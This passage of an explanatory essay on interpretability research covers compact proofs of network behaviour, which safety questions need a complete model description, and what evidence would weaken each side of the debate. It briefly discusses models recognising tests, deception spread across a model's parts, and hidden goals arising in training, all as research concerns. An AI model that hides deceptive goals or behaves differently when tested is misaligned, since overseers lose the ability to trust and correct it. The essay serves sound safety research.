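The remaining error had no visible structure. A network's attention scores come from multiplying several tables of weights, each of which follows a simple pattern with small irregularities. In practice, the irregularities mostly cancel. For example, ten thousand errors of one unit with random signs typically add up to about 100. But a proof has to allow for a total of 10,000 unless it can rule that out. Gross and colleagues found no way to do so except by multiplying out the tables, which is the work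 they were trying to avoid. When they simplified each table separately, the proof no longer guaranteed anything useful.

They suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up. If so, it will be harder to write compact proofs for larger networks with many layers, even if people understand their main mechanisms. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens, though these would no longer be proofs. The networks they studied were tiny, and they report that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

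*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade explanations for accuracy and simplicity together. In a follow-up study, Wilson Wu and colleagues applied the method to networks that had learned to combine permutations. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from previously published explanations, but a more complete explanation provided one for many of the networks.

### Which safety questions need a complete description?

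Researchers can detect one known mechanism without understanding the rest of the network. If suppressing a pattern of activity stops a model from recognising tests, that pattern matters to how the model recognises them. Finding nothing is less informative, because the mechanism may exist in a form that the researchers' tools can't detect.

Claims that something never happens are much harder to support. A guarantee of 95.3 per cent accuracy, as in the experiment with four numbers, allows almost 800,000 wrong answers without showing where they are. Similarly, if a system passes 3,000 randomly chosen tests, one can be about 95 per cent confident that its error rate on such tests is below 0.1 per cent, but an opponent who looks for the exceptions may still find them, as happened to KataGo.

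| Question | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| Does the network use this particular mechanism? | Finding the mechanism and changing the behaviour by altering it |
| Why did it give this answer? | A trace for that input, confirmed by experiments |
| How often is it right on ordinary inputs? | Random tests for an estimate, a proof for a guarantee |
| Can it ever take this particular action? | A proof that covers every input, or an outside barrier |
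| Can it ever do anything harmful? | The same for every kind of harm, plus an exact definition of harm |

A proof that covers every input doesn't have to describe every part of the network, because it can show that some parts are too weak to change the result. A barrier outside the network requires even less description. A chess program that checks each move against a list of legal moves before playing it can't make an illegal move, whatever its network computes. Park recommends simple measures of this kind, such as limiting the actions an AI can take, but they work only for harms that somebody can specify in advance.

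Excluding every harmful behaviour comes closest to requiring a complete description of a model. Barez and colleagues consider ambitious interpretability the most suitable long-term approach for guaranteeing that a model is harmless. They rate it as more robust against deceptive models than the pragmatic approach but much harder to apply to large models. These ratings are their judgement rather than experimental results. Suzuki and Wang's theorem suggests that a complete description may be too long to read.

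One proposal is to list every feature in a network and check that none is dangerous. In *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël objects that deception may be spread across the model so that no single part is deceptive. Shapiro's chess rules had a harmless version of this problem when two plans interfered with each other, even though each small tree was right about its own plan.

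### What would count as evidence against each side?

Hardly anyone in this debate has named a result that would change their mind, but we can infer some from their arguments. Hendrycks and Hiscott want the field's funding and attention to depend on its track record. Their position would therefore be weaker if mechanistic methods repeatedly beat simple baselines on practical tasks, and still did so on new data and larger models.

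Park concedes that a detailed understanding may be possible in theory, given enough time and computing power. His position would be weaker if researchers could use a large model's internals to predict how it will act in unfamiliar conditions, with less effort than testing it there. The prediction about the bracket circuit succeeded in this way, but in a very small model.

The natural way to judge ambitious interpretability is by how much of a model's performance its explanations account for. Researchers can measure this by replacing part of a model with the explanation and seeing how much worse the model gets. A sceptic in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* argues that current work fails to explain much of this performance. The ambitious programme would look much less promising if that stayed true for years despite better tools, or if explanations had to grow as fast as the models.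 Its advocates haven't set a deadline. Filan's challenge has no published solution after five years, but nobody appears to have made the ten-person-year effort he thought necessary.

Pragmatists expect success on proxy tasks to carry over to more powerful systems. They would be wrong if methods that find planted goals routinely missed goals that arise during ordinary training. Such misses would be hard to notice, because nobody knows in advance which goals an ordinarily trained system has.
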